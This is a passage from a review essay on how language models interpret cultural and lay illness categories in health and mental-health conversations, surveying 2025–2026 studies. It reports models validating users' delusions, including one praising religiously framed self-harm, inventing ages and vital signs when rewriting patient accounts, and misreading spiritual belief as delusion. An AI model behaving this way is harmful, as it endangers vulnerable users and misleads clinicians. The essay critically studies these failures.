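Xu and Hu made the Chinese posts by translating English ones with DeepL and checking the translations. This keeps the content constant, but it also means that the posts contain no complaint of weak nerves or blocked *qì* unless an English speaker happened to write one. The study therefore shows that the language of a message can change a model's assessment of how ill the writer is, but not how a model handles a Chinese illness category. Writing in the local language also may not make a model more sympathetic to local ideas of illness, since here Chinese brought more stigma and less recognition of severe distress.

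Xu and Hu argue that developers should check whether a model applies comparable standards in different languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) places their work among studies that treat any difference between languages as a failure. Other researchers hold that correct answers can differ. For example, one evaluation of a health chatbot for Indian women found that suitable dietary advice lost marks on a widely used benchmark because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. On another benchmark, Africa Health Check, medical language models defaulted to Western treatments even where the local health system would prescribe something else.

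Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether models' medical answers should stay the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches that prevail in the culture of the language used. They did not test models' medical answers.

| Profession | Number surveyed | Real professionals who preferred consistency | Models in the same role that preferred consistency |
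|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| Language technology research | 121 | 61.2% | 80.0% |

The last column shows 11 open models that answered the survey in the role of a professional from one of the three countries. Their responses overstated how many doctors want uniform answers. They also did not reproduce the gap between American medical professionals, 57 per cent of whom preferred adaptation, and German ones, 35 per cent of whom did.

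The survey offered a narrow choice, since someone could reasonably reject adaptation to a language and still want a model to adapt to what a particular user has told it. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca, who have different ideas about illness. If a woman writes in English that her mother had an ataque, that word is a better clue to how she understands illness than the language she writes in.

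### Clues in conversation and statements of identity

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, tested whether models pick up clues of this sort. They created 60 personas from six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and gave each one a random selection of its culture's values, so one persona might defer to the family's elders while another from the same culture made decisions alone. Each persona then had 18 conversations with a chatbot, showing its habits without saying where it was from. After that, the models answered 52 health questions for each persona.

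The researchers scored separately how often an answer suited the norms that a persona follows and the norms that it avoids. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Suited norms the persona follows | Suited norms the persona avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and the 18 conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
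| The persona's norms, spelled out | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The top row, where GPT-5.2 had no information about the persona, accounts for most of the gap between the columns. Its answers already suited the persona on nearly half of the norms that personas avoid, because an ordinary answer addressed to an individual suits someone who does not consult the elders. The conversations changed its answers very little. Even when the prompt listed the norms, its answers suited the persona on less than a quarter of the norms that the persona follows.

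The low percentages call for caution. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and scored the responses, and in a sample of 50 responses it agreed with the two human annotators only 64 and 62 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. A good answer to a short question also may not need to mention every norm on a checklist. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure, and it suggests a strong default that hints in a conversation do little to change. But the norms concern matters such as diet and family decisions, so it is unknown whether a persona's talk of khyâl would have had more effect.

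A plain statement of identity can have the opposite problem. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of about 1,300 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness. The posts were otherwise unchanged and did not mention identity. The researchers sent every version to six models and checked whether each reply presented the identity as a cause of the distress.

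On one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually did not blame the writer's identity. It did so in 8.7 per cent of replies to members of marginalised groups and 0.3 per cent of replies to members of majority groups, but the figure for immigrants was 34 per cent. In the example replies, the identity replaced another concern. When a White writer mentioned worries about rent, the reply listed "financial worries" among the causes of stress. When the writer of the same post was an immigrant, the reply listed "your immigration status" instead. In another reply, shame about emotions became shame about being bisexual.

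In Kleinman's terms, the language model has replaced the cause in the writer's explanatory model with one of its own. The clinic staff in California made the same mistake about the Mexican father. Goel and colleagues also make the connection to Kleinman, noting that his approach is to ask people for their explanation. They acknowledge that the language model's guess may sometimes be right, since discrimination does cause distress. However, the post contained no evidence for it.

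Conventional safety checks would have missed this, because models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis lines at almost the same rate whatever the identity. When the researchers added guidelines written with a clinician, replies that blamed the identity fell to under 1 per cent overall, but the models also became less likely to mention identity at all, which would be a poor solution for someone whose immigration status really was the trouble. All the posts were in English and used US identity categories, so the study provides little evidence about how a model would treat a Shona or Khmer speaker.

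The results of the two experiments are compatible. GPT-5.2 made little use of detailed evidence about how a person lives, while Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes drew a large conclusion from a single word. The corresponding errors with illness categories would be ignoring a user's mention of khyâl and assuming that a user believes in khyâl because she is Cambodian. A model would avoid both errors by asking the user what she thinks is wrong with her.

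### Spiritual beliefs and delusions

Some local explanations of illness involve spirits, ancestors or witchcraft. A model that mistook such an explanation for a symptom of psychosis would make a more serious error than one that translated *nervios* as "anxiety". Psychiatrists do not ordinarily call a belief delusional if the person's community shares it, but a model has to judge from a few messages whether it does.

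*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how six models respond to people in distress, with and without delusions. Another language model played 30 fictional users based on published cases. Each user had two versions of a 16-turn conversation and became steadily more distressed in both, but held a delusion in only one. The delusion was that the AI was conscious, that it could replace human relationships, or that the user had a divine mission.

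In part of the study, the researchers had four open models decide whether the user was delusional before each reply. This table gives their errors on messages that expressed at least mild distress:

| Model | Ordinary distress that it called delusional | Delusions that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 16% |

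One of Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms involved a 50-year-old Latina former teacher whose mother was in hospital. The woman wanted to try sage smudging (burning sage for its smoke) and lavender oil. She felt the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit, and her sister called her irrational. The model diagnosed a "spiritual-messianic" delusion and wrote itself a recommendation to gently challenge her thinking. It then asked her, "What makes you think that the doctors are giving up on her?"

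Aquilina and colleagues regard this as an ordinary family disagreement and say the woman wants to add the sage and oil to the hospital's treatment, but in her message she says she wants to try them "instead" of the medicines. On this evidence she is not delusional, but there is a real danger that her mother will go without treatment. The model treated her belief as the problem and so missed this danger. It might have done better to ask what the sage would do for her mother's spirit and whether her mother could have both the sage and the medicine. This would have taken her explanation seriously and protected the patient.

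The 62 per cent rate comes from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had instructed to look for delusions. It does not measure how often the model would misjudge spiritual language in ordinary use. The other three models checked raised far fewer false alarms. The researchers did not run the check on the two commercial models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so those models' false alarm rates are unknown.

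Without the check, the open models made the opposite mistake. When users were delusional, Llama-3.3-70B endorsed the delusion to some degree in 41 per cent of its replies, and the other three open models did so in 53 to 61 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in under 5 per cent. In the delusional version of her case, the same former teacher believed that the care team was poisoning her mother and that only she could see it. Qwen3-30B told her that she was ready to bring her mother "back to life". In another conversation, a young man from a Somali family described hitting his own head as a discipline like that of the prophets. OLMo-3-7B called this "beautiful and profound", although it had urged him to get help when he described the same act without religious language.

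When the researchers asked the open models to rate users' distress, the models detected it almost as often in delusional conversations as in ordinary ones. However, their replies to delusional users did less to address it. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help in 37.2 per cent of its replies to ordinary distress but only 8.3 per cent of its replies to delusional users.

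The results do not support a rule that a model should never enter into a user's view of the world. In a sample of the conversations, Aquilina and colleagues counted how many turns in a row a model accepted the user's premises without challenge. Longer runs went with fewer referrals to help when users were delusional (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more when users were only distressed (0.26). These correlations do not show that accepting the premises caused either result, but they give no reason to think that a model must reject a woman's account of her *qì dǔ* to notice that she needs a doctor.

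A user who was harming herself refused to call anyone because she did not want people to "fix" her. GPT-5.5 accepted that she wanted understanding, said it did not agree that she should go on hurting herself, and suggested she tell a crisis line that she wanted company and no advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 was as reluctant as GPT-5.5 to endorse delusions, but it dismissed users' feelings more often.

None of the 30 users had a named local illness category, and the study included only three kinds of delusion. A Cambodian who fears that khyâl will burst the vessels in her neck holds a belief that many Khmer speakers share, but a model trained on little text about khyâl might treat it as a delusion. The study gives reason to worry that Llama-3.1-8B would make this mistake, but nobody appears to have tested it.

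*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes one attempt to prevent such mistakes. Its simulated patients include people who speak of *susto* (a Latin American illness that follows a fright), *shenjing shuairuo* or "thinking too much", and the instructions treat these as legitimate ways to express distress rather than as delusions. The simulation also assigns cultural identities independently of diagnoses, so that a model cannot learn to associate a particular disorder with a particular group. However, the reviewers did not necessarily come from the cultures represented, so they could judge whether a case was clinically plausible but not always whether someone with *susto* would describe it that way.

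### The lack of tests on current models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or out of date. Llama-3.1-8B appears in four of the studies, and GPT-4o is the only commercial model in two. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical skills, GPT-4o reached the correct diagnosis in 66.4 per cent of cases, compared with 87.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the open models in the delusion study was even larger. Current models may therefore not share GPT-4o's weaknesses.

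Newer models may be much better at diagnosis and still translate every complaint into a diagnosis. Improving their diagnostic skill might even strengthen this habit if developers reward them for naming the right disorder.

A limited search found no late-2026 tests of frontier models on named lay categories such as *khyâl*, *kufungisisa* or *ataque de nervios*. The nearest was *TreeProbe* (2026), a benchmark that uses Tibetan medicine to look for cultural bias. Tibetan medicine, like Ayurveda, is a scholarly tradition with its own textbooks, so a high score on *TreeProbe* would be weak evidence that a model can represent categories people mostly learn from their families.

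## Experiments and systems that turn patients' words into clinical terms

If a model handles local descriptions of illness badly, a developer can have it restate the patient's message in clinical language before answering. This biomedical translation replaces a local illness term or description with a biomedical symptom or diagnosis. Shivaprakash and colleagues found that a similar step helped embedding models, which sorted Indian mood phrases far better when the phrases were in English. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) examined whether biomedical translation also helps language models answer medical questions.

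### The same case in three voices

The experiment used 1,000 questions from a public collection based on the US medical licensing examination. Each question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, a treatment or an investigation. A Gemini model retold every case in three voices:

- clinical, in the third-person prose of a medical record;
- socioeconomic, in the words of a patient worried about money and work;
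- cultural, in the words of a patient who speaks of family and tradition and describes the body in metaphors.

A separate automated check confirmed that each retelling contained every fact in the original case. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. On average, they were right in 63.5 per cent of cases in the clinical voice, 54.6 per cent in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1 per cent in the cultural voice. All 12 did worse with each patient voice than with the clinical voice, giving about a quarter more wrong answers on average. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of smaller models.

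In one case, a son brings his father, a 53-year-old shopkeeper, to a clinic. Over eight months the father has become irritable, forgetful and rude to customers, and has begun to muddle his accounts and struggle to find words. He recently accused a customer of using black magic on the shop. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. The most tempting wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The table shows what 11 of the models chose.

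| Voice | How the retelling rules out hallucinations | Pick's disease | Lewy body dementia | Huntington's disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | He "denies" hallucinations | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Socioeconomic | "I ain't seeing things" | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Cultural | "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Singh and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the models mistook a metaphor for a symptom. The models gave exactly the same answers to the socioeconomic version, which mentions no phantoms or spirits. That version ends with a copy of the original case, which plainly rules out hallucinations. The sentence about phantoms is also a literal denial rather than a metaphor.

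The wording of the clinical version may matter more. The original case describes a man who is rude to customers and has trouble with money. In the clinical retelling, these become "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", terms that textbooks use for frontotemporal dementia. Part of the diagnosis was thus already in the wording, as it was with "wiry pulse" in the records of Chinese medicine. If this happened often, some of the difference in accuracy arose because the clinical voice helped the models, rather than because the patient's voice hindered them.

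The patient versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, usually added details such as a home remedy, and gave the patient's age as a number only about half the time. These differences do not explain the whole loss of accuracy. In the 106 cases where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, accuracy was still 6.5 points lower than in the clinical voice. But the Gemini model wrote the patient voices at a higher temperature, which makes its wording more varied. Singh and colleagues therefore do not claim that voice alone caused the errors.

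### Rewriting the account before answering

The most successful way to narrow the difference uses the same model twice. First, the model is instructed to rewrite the patient's account as a clinician would, in the third person and in standard medical terms. It must keep the patient's age and sex, every symptom reported or denied, all numbers and test results, the medical history and any remedies taken. It must leave out money worries, work and family pressures, emotions and metaphors, and it must not add anything or suggest a diagnosis. The model then receives only the rewritten case, the question and the possible answers, and chooses an answer.

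One of the 12 models could not produce usable rewrites. The averages for the other 11 were:

| What the model did | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patient voices | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reasoned step by step, then answered | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Answered after an instruction to ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
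| Rewrote the account, then answered from the rewrite | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Filled in a form, then answered from the form | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Answered from the patient's account and the form together | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |

Rewriting halved the difference between the voices and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points. In the shopkeeper's case, eight of the 11 models now chose Pick's disease when given the cultural version, but only five did when given the socioeconomic one.

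However, reasoning step by step helped the patient voices just as much, without requiring the model to discard anything. On the cultural voice, accuracy averaged 57.8 per cent with reasoning and 57.6 per cent with rewriting. Rewriting leaves a smaller difference between the voices because reasoning also improves the answers to the clinical voice. That difference matters to a hospital that wants to serve all its patients equally well. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but did not test the combination.

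Models also invented facts when rewriting, despite being instructed to add nothing. In 34 per cent of the rewritten patient accounts, the model gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically wrong by about eight years. It invented a vital sign, a laboratory value or a dose in 29 per cent of rewrites from the socioeconomic voice and 19 per cent from the cultural voice. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. In a real clinic, a doctor might also act on a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Singh and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep the patient's account in view and warn against replacing it with a rewrite in the medical record.

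The version with a form had fixed fields such as symptoms, test results and medications. Its instructions were stricter than those for rewriting, and required the model to remove herbal teas, home remedies and other traditional medicine, and to replace a patient's own name for an inhaler, such as "breath-guard", with the standard word. The form narrowed the difference about as much as rewriting did, but only by making the answers worse for every voice. It preserved 72 per cent of the facts in the cultural accounts, compared with 81 per cent for the rewrite.

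Leaving out home remedies is a mistake even by biomedical standards. The Cantonese patient in Massachusetts took herbs alongside his antidepressants, and even a doctor with no interest in wind disorders would need to know that in case they interacted. The form also left out other facts, such as negative findings and details of exposures. Singh and colleagues did not test the removal of remedies separately, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from that omission.

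### What a biomedical answer key can measure

The experiment supports translating patients' words into biomedical terms when the user wants a biomedical answer. The shopkeeper's family needs to know that he probably has dementia, and a model should not miss this because of how he talks. But every question in the experiment has a biomedical answer, so the score does not measure what the words discarded in translation meant.

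Suppose a woman shouts, trembles and feels her heart pound after a quarrel with her sister. Many Latin Americans would call this an ataque de nervios. A model following the rewriting instructions would probably keep the trembling and the pounding heart but drop the quarrel because it is a family pressure, leaving a description close to that of a panic attack. If the answer key contains "panic disorder", the rewrite will improve the score by removing one of the features that distinguish an ataque from panic.

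Dropping metaphors causes a similar problem, because the model must first classify phrases as metaphorical or literal. The instructions forbid it to interpret anything, but treating a "tired heart" as a metaphor is an interpretation. It would misread the Chinese patients Wu describes, who mean the phrase literally.

The experiment also varied patients' style much more than their illness categories. In the clinical retelling, the shopkeeper's accusation of witchcraft becomes "paranoid ideation". This is reasonable here because his behaviour has changed and his son is alarmed, although in some communities such an accusation could be an ordinary explanation for bad trade. But the shopkeeper disowns the accusation in both patient versions, admitting in one that it sounds crazy and blaming his own confusion in the other. The cultural version mentions fasting and prayer, but he never explains his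 illness in a way his doctor would dispute. Someone who fears khyâl disagrees with the doctor about both what is wrong and how to describe it.

The cultural voice also does not belong to any particular culture. The shopkeeper says that words hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket", but he gives his blood pressure as 134/76. Three physicians rated the realism of 300 retellings on a scale from 1 to 5. The clinical voice averaged 4.89, the socioeconomic voice 4.64 and the cultural voice 4.19. The physicians agreed poorly with one another, and one gave every retelling the top score. No sociolinguist or community member checked whether real people talk this way. Singh and colleagues accept that the voices are templates rather than portraits of real communities, so the loss of about ten points does not reliably indicate how much a real patient would lose.

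### How interpreters and clinicians edit patients' words

Human interpreters also replace patients' unfamiliar expressions with words that clinicians recognise, such as "sad", "anxious" or "stressed". Researchers call this "cultural editing", according to Sanford. It lets the consultation continue but removes the ideas behind the patient's phrase. For example, a Spanish speaker who feels *apagado*, or "dimmed", may have lost hope, but a clinician could take the word to mean ordinary tiredness. Many older immigrants rely on relatives to interpret, who may leave out anything sensitive or upsetting.

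*When Distress Goes Unseen* (Pena-Díaz and García Santiago, 2026) analyses recordings of 15 consultations at a Madrid hospital in which interpreters worked with speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian or Ukrainian. The biomedical information generally came through recognisably, but some expressions of distress were lost because the interpreter softened or shortened them or the clinician did not follow them up. These losses resemble those that Singh and colleagues' instructions require, although nobody had given the interpreters a list of what to keep and drop. The researchers chose these consultations because checked transcripts were available, so the study cannot show how common such losses are.

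Interpreters also differ in how much they edit. A professional in a focus group for *Cultural psychiatry in Flanders, Belgium* recalled a bereaved Palestinian man who began reciting Koran verses. The Arabic interpreter would translate every verse, while the group's Pashtun interpreter would say only that things were becoming religious. The shorter version is accurate, but a clinician could understand the man's grief very differently depending on whether the verses were about patience or punishment.

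Even an exact translation can mislead. Another professional in the Flemish study described an Afghan boy for whom "stress" meant something like the destruction of everything, while the staff used it to mean everyday strain. A model asked to replace lay words with clinical ones would have no reason to change "stress", since clinicians use it too.

Professional codes do not settle how much an interpreter should explain. *Interpreting in healthcare*, a review of the ethical literature, found 101 publications that discuss the interpreter as a "linguistic conduit", who conveys everything without adding, omitting or changing meaning. It found 58 that discuss the interpreter as a cultural broker and 53 that discuss the interpreter as the patient's advocate. Most raised the concern that the conduit role is incompatible with the other two. The instructions for rewriting contain a similar conflict,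 because they forbid additions, as a conduit's code would, but require the model to omit whole kinds of material.

White and colleagues discuss another role, "epistemic brokering", in which the interpreter reshapes what the patient and the clinician know so that each can use it. This can make the interpreter a gatekeeper or even a partner in the diagnosis. A rewriting model has tighter control over what gets through, because the second step depends entirely on the model's output. An interpreter who is unsure what *apagado* means to a patient can ask, whereas the models in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to work from a single message.

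Little is known about whether such editing changes diagnoses. Yu, Rodriguez and Wu propose an experiment in which some clinicians receive a literal translation of a patient's words and others receive an explanation of their cultural context. The explanation would need careful wording. Telling clinicians that *qì dǔ* can convey grief, for instance, gives them a possible diagnosis as well as context, and a change in their answers might reflect only that hint.

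At the University of California, Irvine, clinicians edited notes that a program called Abridge had drafted from recorded consultations. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 sections of these drafts with the final notes. They used a dictionary that pairs lay terms with clinical equivalents, and counted a swap when a lay term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent appeared there. Swaps, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension", occurred in only 5.8 per cent of sections and made up about 1 per cent of all deletions of lay terms.

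Clinicians mostly made the notes shorter, cutting lay terms by 28.1 per cent and clinical terms by 29.1 per cent. These totals give little support to Cho and colleagues' interpretation of the editing as a shift towards clinical language. Editing could still remove a patient's explanation, and the dictionary method would not detect the loss of a word like *khyâl* unless the dictionary included it. The comparison also starts from the draft, so it cannot show what the program changed or left out when it turned the conversation into a note.

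### An ontology for Indian languages

Another approach is to record the links between patients' words and diagnoses where people can inspect and dispute them. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the relations between them. It would link expressions that patients use to related expressions in the same language, to equivalents in other languages, and to the diagnostic categories in ICD-11 and the DSM-5 that they may correspond to.

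A language model would suggest the links, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Native speakers would then check how people use the expression, mental health practitioners would judge its clinical relevance, and anthropologists and other cultural experts would check that its local meaning was preserved. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the ontology would keep both interpretations. An expression could also be left without a clinical equivalent, an option the rewriting instructions do not clearly allow.

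Kandala and colleagues give the example of a Hindi speaker who reports feeling *ghabraahat*. The entry would explain that people commonly use the phrase for passing stress or sadness, and that it may correspond to symptoms of anxiety if it persists but is not enough for a diagnosis. A clinician would see the patient's phrase and the interpretation side by side. Yet in their introduction, Kandala and colleagues translate the same sentence as "I am anxious", which shows that even researchers who want to preserve an expression can easily fall back on the nearest English word.

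A more serious gap in the design is that none of its three kinds of link records what people think causes their distress or what would relieve it. A Shona version could link *kufungisisa* to depression but could not record the belief that thinking too much about a debt makes a person ill. The evaluation plan also sets a target for agreement between annotators, which fits poorly with the ontology's purpose of preserving genuine disagreement. Kandala and colleagues present no results, so it is not yet known whether enough qualified reviewers would take part or whether clinicians would read the explanations.

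### Training a model to interview patients

An interviewing model can ask what a patient means before it chooses a clinical term. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained a small Gemini model to do this. A second model simulated the patient, and a third scored the finished interview. The model in training interviewed each simulated patient several times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the higher-scoring interviews.

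The researchers then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 cases, and both the trained and the untrained model handled every case. Other psychiatrists rated the transcripts and preferred the trained model's in 46 cases. They judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for the untrained model. The trained model's interviews had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model's. The longer interviews gave patients far more chances to explain what was wrong, although this helps only if the model asks them to.

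The marking gives the model little direct reason to ask what the patient thinks is wrong. None of the 28 standard criteria covers this, although the marks for gathering information and building a relationship may reward it indirectly. Every simulated patient also has a diagnosis for the model to discover. The model can therefore learn to accept *susto* or "thinking too much" as a legitimate way to speak and still treat it as a clue to something else. This is the same order of priority as in the DSM-5. It suits a patient who has a disorder, but many of the people with local concepts of distress in Kohrt and colleagues' review did not have depression.

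The simulated patients may also be unlike real people with *susto*. A language model wrote the 48,243 psychiatric training cases, and clinicians did not review them individually. Psychiatrists reviewed the 127 cases used in the automated evaluation, but 48 of the 54 reviewers lived in the United States. All the interviews were in English. The trained model therefore learned about *susto* largely from another model's simulation of how someone with *susto* would talk to an American psychiatrist.

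## Studies with users and communities

Real users may raise beliefs that the designers of a simulated patient did not include. In a study in Lahore, a chatbot misunderstood a question about an idea that its designers had heard women debate in workshops.

### Hot and cold medicines in Lahore

In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot to answer questions about menstruation in Pakistan, where the national curriculum omits sexual and reproductive health. They began with six workshops in which 30 women at a public college tried ChatGPT and discussed what they had heard about periods. A gynaecologist wrote answers to the questions and myths that came up. The chatbot, which runs on GPT-4o, looks up the most similar of these answers before it replies. The researchers also instructed it to suit its advice to local beliefs and practices. After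 a short pilot, 13 students aged 18 to 22 used the chatbot for two weeks, exchanged 403 messages with it and gave interviews.

Many people in Pakistan believe that each food or medicine has a *taseer*, an intrinsic quality that heats or cools the body and is unrelated to temperature. In this view, eggs and meat are *garam* (hot) and can make bleeding heavier, while yogurt and cucumber are *thandi* (cold). One user asked a chatbot whether medicines used in dental treatment could increase menstrual bleeding, and it replied that some drugs affect clotting. She then asked, "Is dental treatment medicine warm, that's why it causes bleeding?" The chatbot took "warm" literally, told her that medicines are not warm and went back to discussing side effects.

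Anyone competent with *taseer* would recognise the woman's inference that a medicine which makes bleeding heavier is probably hot. Someone who shared the idea might have asked which medicine she took and what she was eating with it. The two explanations were also closer than the chatbot's reply suggested, since the medicine is responsible in both. GPT-4o may well be able to define *taseer* when asked, but it did not use the category when a user relied on it.

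Shahnawaz and colleagues propose that chatbots practise "epistemic bridging", or connecting what a user already believes with the biomedical explanation. If a woman attributed her cramps to dirty blood, the chatbot would first agree that the pain is real, then explain that it comes from prostaglandins, chemicals that make the womb contract. The researchers want future systems to treat ideas like *taseer* as "valid entry points for dialogue".

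Bridging should keep more conversations going than flat correction, but they still end with the biomedical explanation. A woman who wanted to know whether yogurt would balance a hot medicine would learn about clotting instead. Shahnawaz and colleagues also criticise ChatGPT for treating a local myth as a medical possibility. When somebody in the workshops asked whether "filthy blood" stays inside the body, ChatGPT replied once that no impurity remains, and another time that filthy blood left inside could be a reason to see a doctor. The researchers have good reason to be stricter here, because a woman who believes that filth is trapped inside her may be frightened, while one who eats cucumber to cool down comes to no harm.

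### Medical names for dismissed pain

The chatbot often introduced medical terms that users had not mentioned. It explained menopause when someone asked at what age periods end, and premenstrual syndrome when others asked about pain before a period. Shahnawaz and colleagues argue that this benefited users because people around them tend to dismiss such pain as a normal part of being a woman, and a recognised medical name makes it a health concern that deserves attention.

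This is the researchers' interpretation of the chats, and the interviews they quote support it only indirectly. One user came to trust the chatbot after she searched for a condition on Google and found the same name there. Another, who had never taken medicine for period pain, decided to try it after the chatbot told her it was safe. A third was glad that the chatbot's answers "negated the things that our families believed".

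Even this indirect evidence counts against the assumption that local terms always serve people better. A relative had described menopause to one workshop participant as the time when women are no longer excused from prayer. A practising Muslim learns something important about her life from this description, but it gives her no reason to ask a doctor about irregular bleeding. A young woman may also want the medical term because her family does not use it, and she can use it to argue with them.

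With only 13 users, the study can show that a misunderstanding happens but not how often. It also can't establish how often replies are harmful. The researchers saw no harmful replies, but if 7 in every 1,000 were harmful, a run of 403 independent replies would still contain none about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because messages from the same person are not independent and some of the 403 may not have been questions.

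The users were also volunteers invited by a fellow student, so women who would find the subject immodest probably stayed away. Participants knew that the researchers could read their chats, which may have discouraged some questions. Even so, the private chats covered pregnancy, urinary infections and polycystic ovary syndrome, none of which came up in the workshops. Researchers who rely on group discussions to learn which illness categories people use may therefore miss the ones people find embarrassing.

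Nobody reported an inappropriate answer in the interviews, and the researchers found the *taseer* misunderstanding by reading the chats. Users liked the chatbot for reasons that don't depend on whether it understands what they mean by "warm". It was private, quick and cheap on mobile data, and one woman relaxed when it used a feminine verb form, which she took to mean it was female.

### "Mental" illness in Arabic

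A model can also impose an English category on a language that divides illness differently. Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, pasted six consultations from an Arabic mental health forum into ChatGPT-3.5. They found 102 errors in its 43 replies:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling | 34 |
| Repetition | 30 |
| Contradicting the user | 9 |
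| Ignoring a question | 7 |
| Lack of social awareness, such as advising Saudi women to avoid alcohol | 6 |
| Wrong information | 4 |
| Other | 12 |

One piece of wrong information came from the word "mental". English speakers use it for everything from anxiety to hallucinations, but Arabic psychology uses *nafsī* for conditions such as anxiety and depression and *ʿaqlī* for psychosis. ChatGPT used *ʿaqlī* where it needed *nafsī*, so its advice about antidepressants appeared to be a warning that anyone who stopped taking them suddenly might become psychotic, which could easily have terrified a reader.

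Al-Otaibi and colleagues attribute the mistake to direct translation from English. This is consistent with evidence that some models represent concepts in a form close to English, although the researchers examined only the model's replies, not its internal states. Both Arabic words are professional terms, so the model lost a distinction that Arabic-speaking psychologists make rather than a folk category.

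Al-Otaibi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-3.5 can interact effectively, because they judged only five of the 102 errors serious enough to make a conversation break down. The total is a poor guide to harm, since a wrong verb ending counts the same as a false warning of psychosis. It also depends on how the coders counted. One found 88 errors and the other about 100, partly because only the second counted repeated mistakes. The people who wrote the forum posts never saw the replies, so nobody knows which errors would have upset them.

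The researchers collected the replies in September 2023, and newer models almost certainly write better Arabic. They may still confuse *nafsī* with *ʿaqlī*, and the confusion would be harder to notice in a fluent reply.

### Religious words in Arabic posts

Alqahtani, Salama and Diab (2026), in *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities*, examined what people write to one another. They analysed 8,147 posts by 607 members of three groups on the social network X for borderline personality disorder, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

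The researchers used GPT-4.1 only to decide whether each post disclosed personal experience of a condition. They kept only users who had disclosed such experience in at least one post or in their profile. To identify explanatory models, they searched the posts for words from lists they had compiled themselves, including a religious list and a medical one, rather than asking GPT-4.1. They drew on Kleinman's work to compile the lists but have not yet validated them.

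In the bipolar group, 10.3 per cent of posts contained both a religious and a medical word, compared with 3.0 per cent in the borderline group. Alqahtani and colleagues cautiously suggest that some people hold both kinds of explanation at once. This is plausible, and the Cantonese patient in Massachusetts did something similar.

But the researchers' closer analysis of the religious language gives this suggestion little support. They searched again with a stricter list, and about 84 per cent of the religious posts they found contained only everyday expressions such as "praise be to God" and "God willing". Only 32 posts in the whole collection presented the condition as a divine trial, as fate or as having a spiritual cause. Someone who writes "Praise be to God, the new dose is working" uses both religious and medical language but does not give a religious explanation. The 10.3 per cent figure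 comes from the broader list, which includes even more everyday expressions.

The sample also probably understates how common religious and supernatural explanations are. Each group is organised around a psychiatric diagnosis, so a man who blames his sleepless, racing weeks on jinn has little reason to join. GPT-4.1 may then have filtered out some of those who did. The researchers compared its decisions with those of two Arabic speakers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The two people's agreement with each other was 0.91. GPT-4.1's agreement with them was 0.63 overall but only about 0.49 for the bipolar group, whose members tend to describe their experience indirectly and in metaphors. If a model recognises plain disclosures more easily, people in the resulting collection will sound more clinical than they are.

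### Whether communities and models agree about distress

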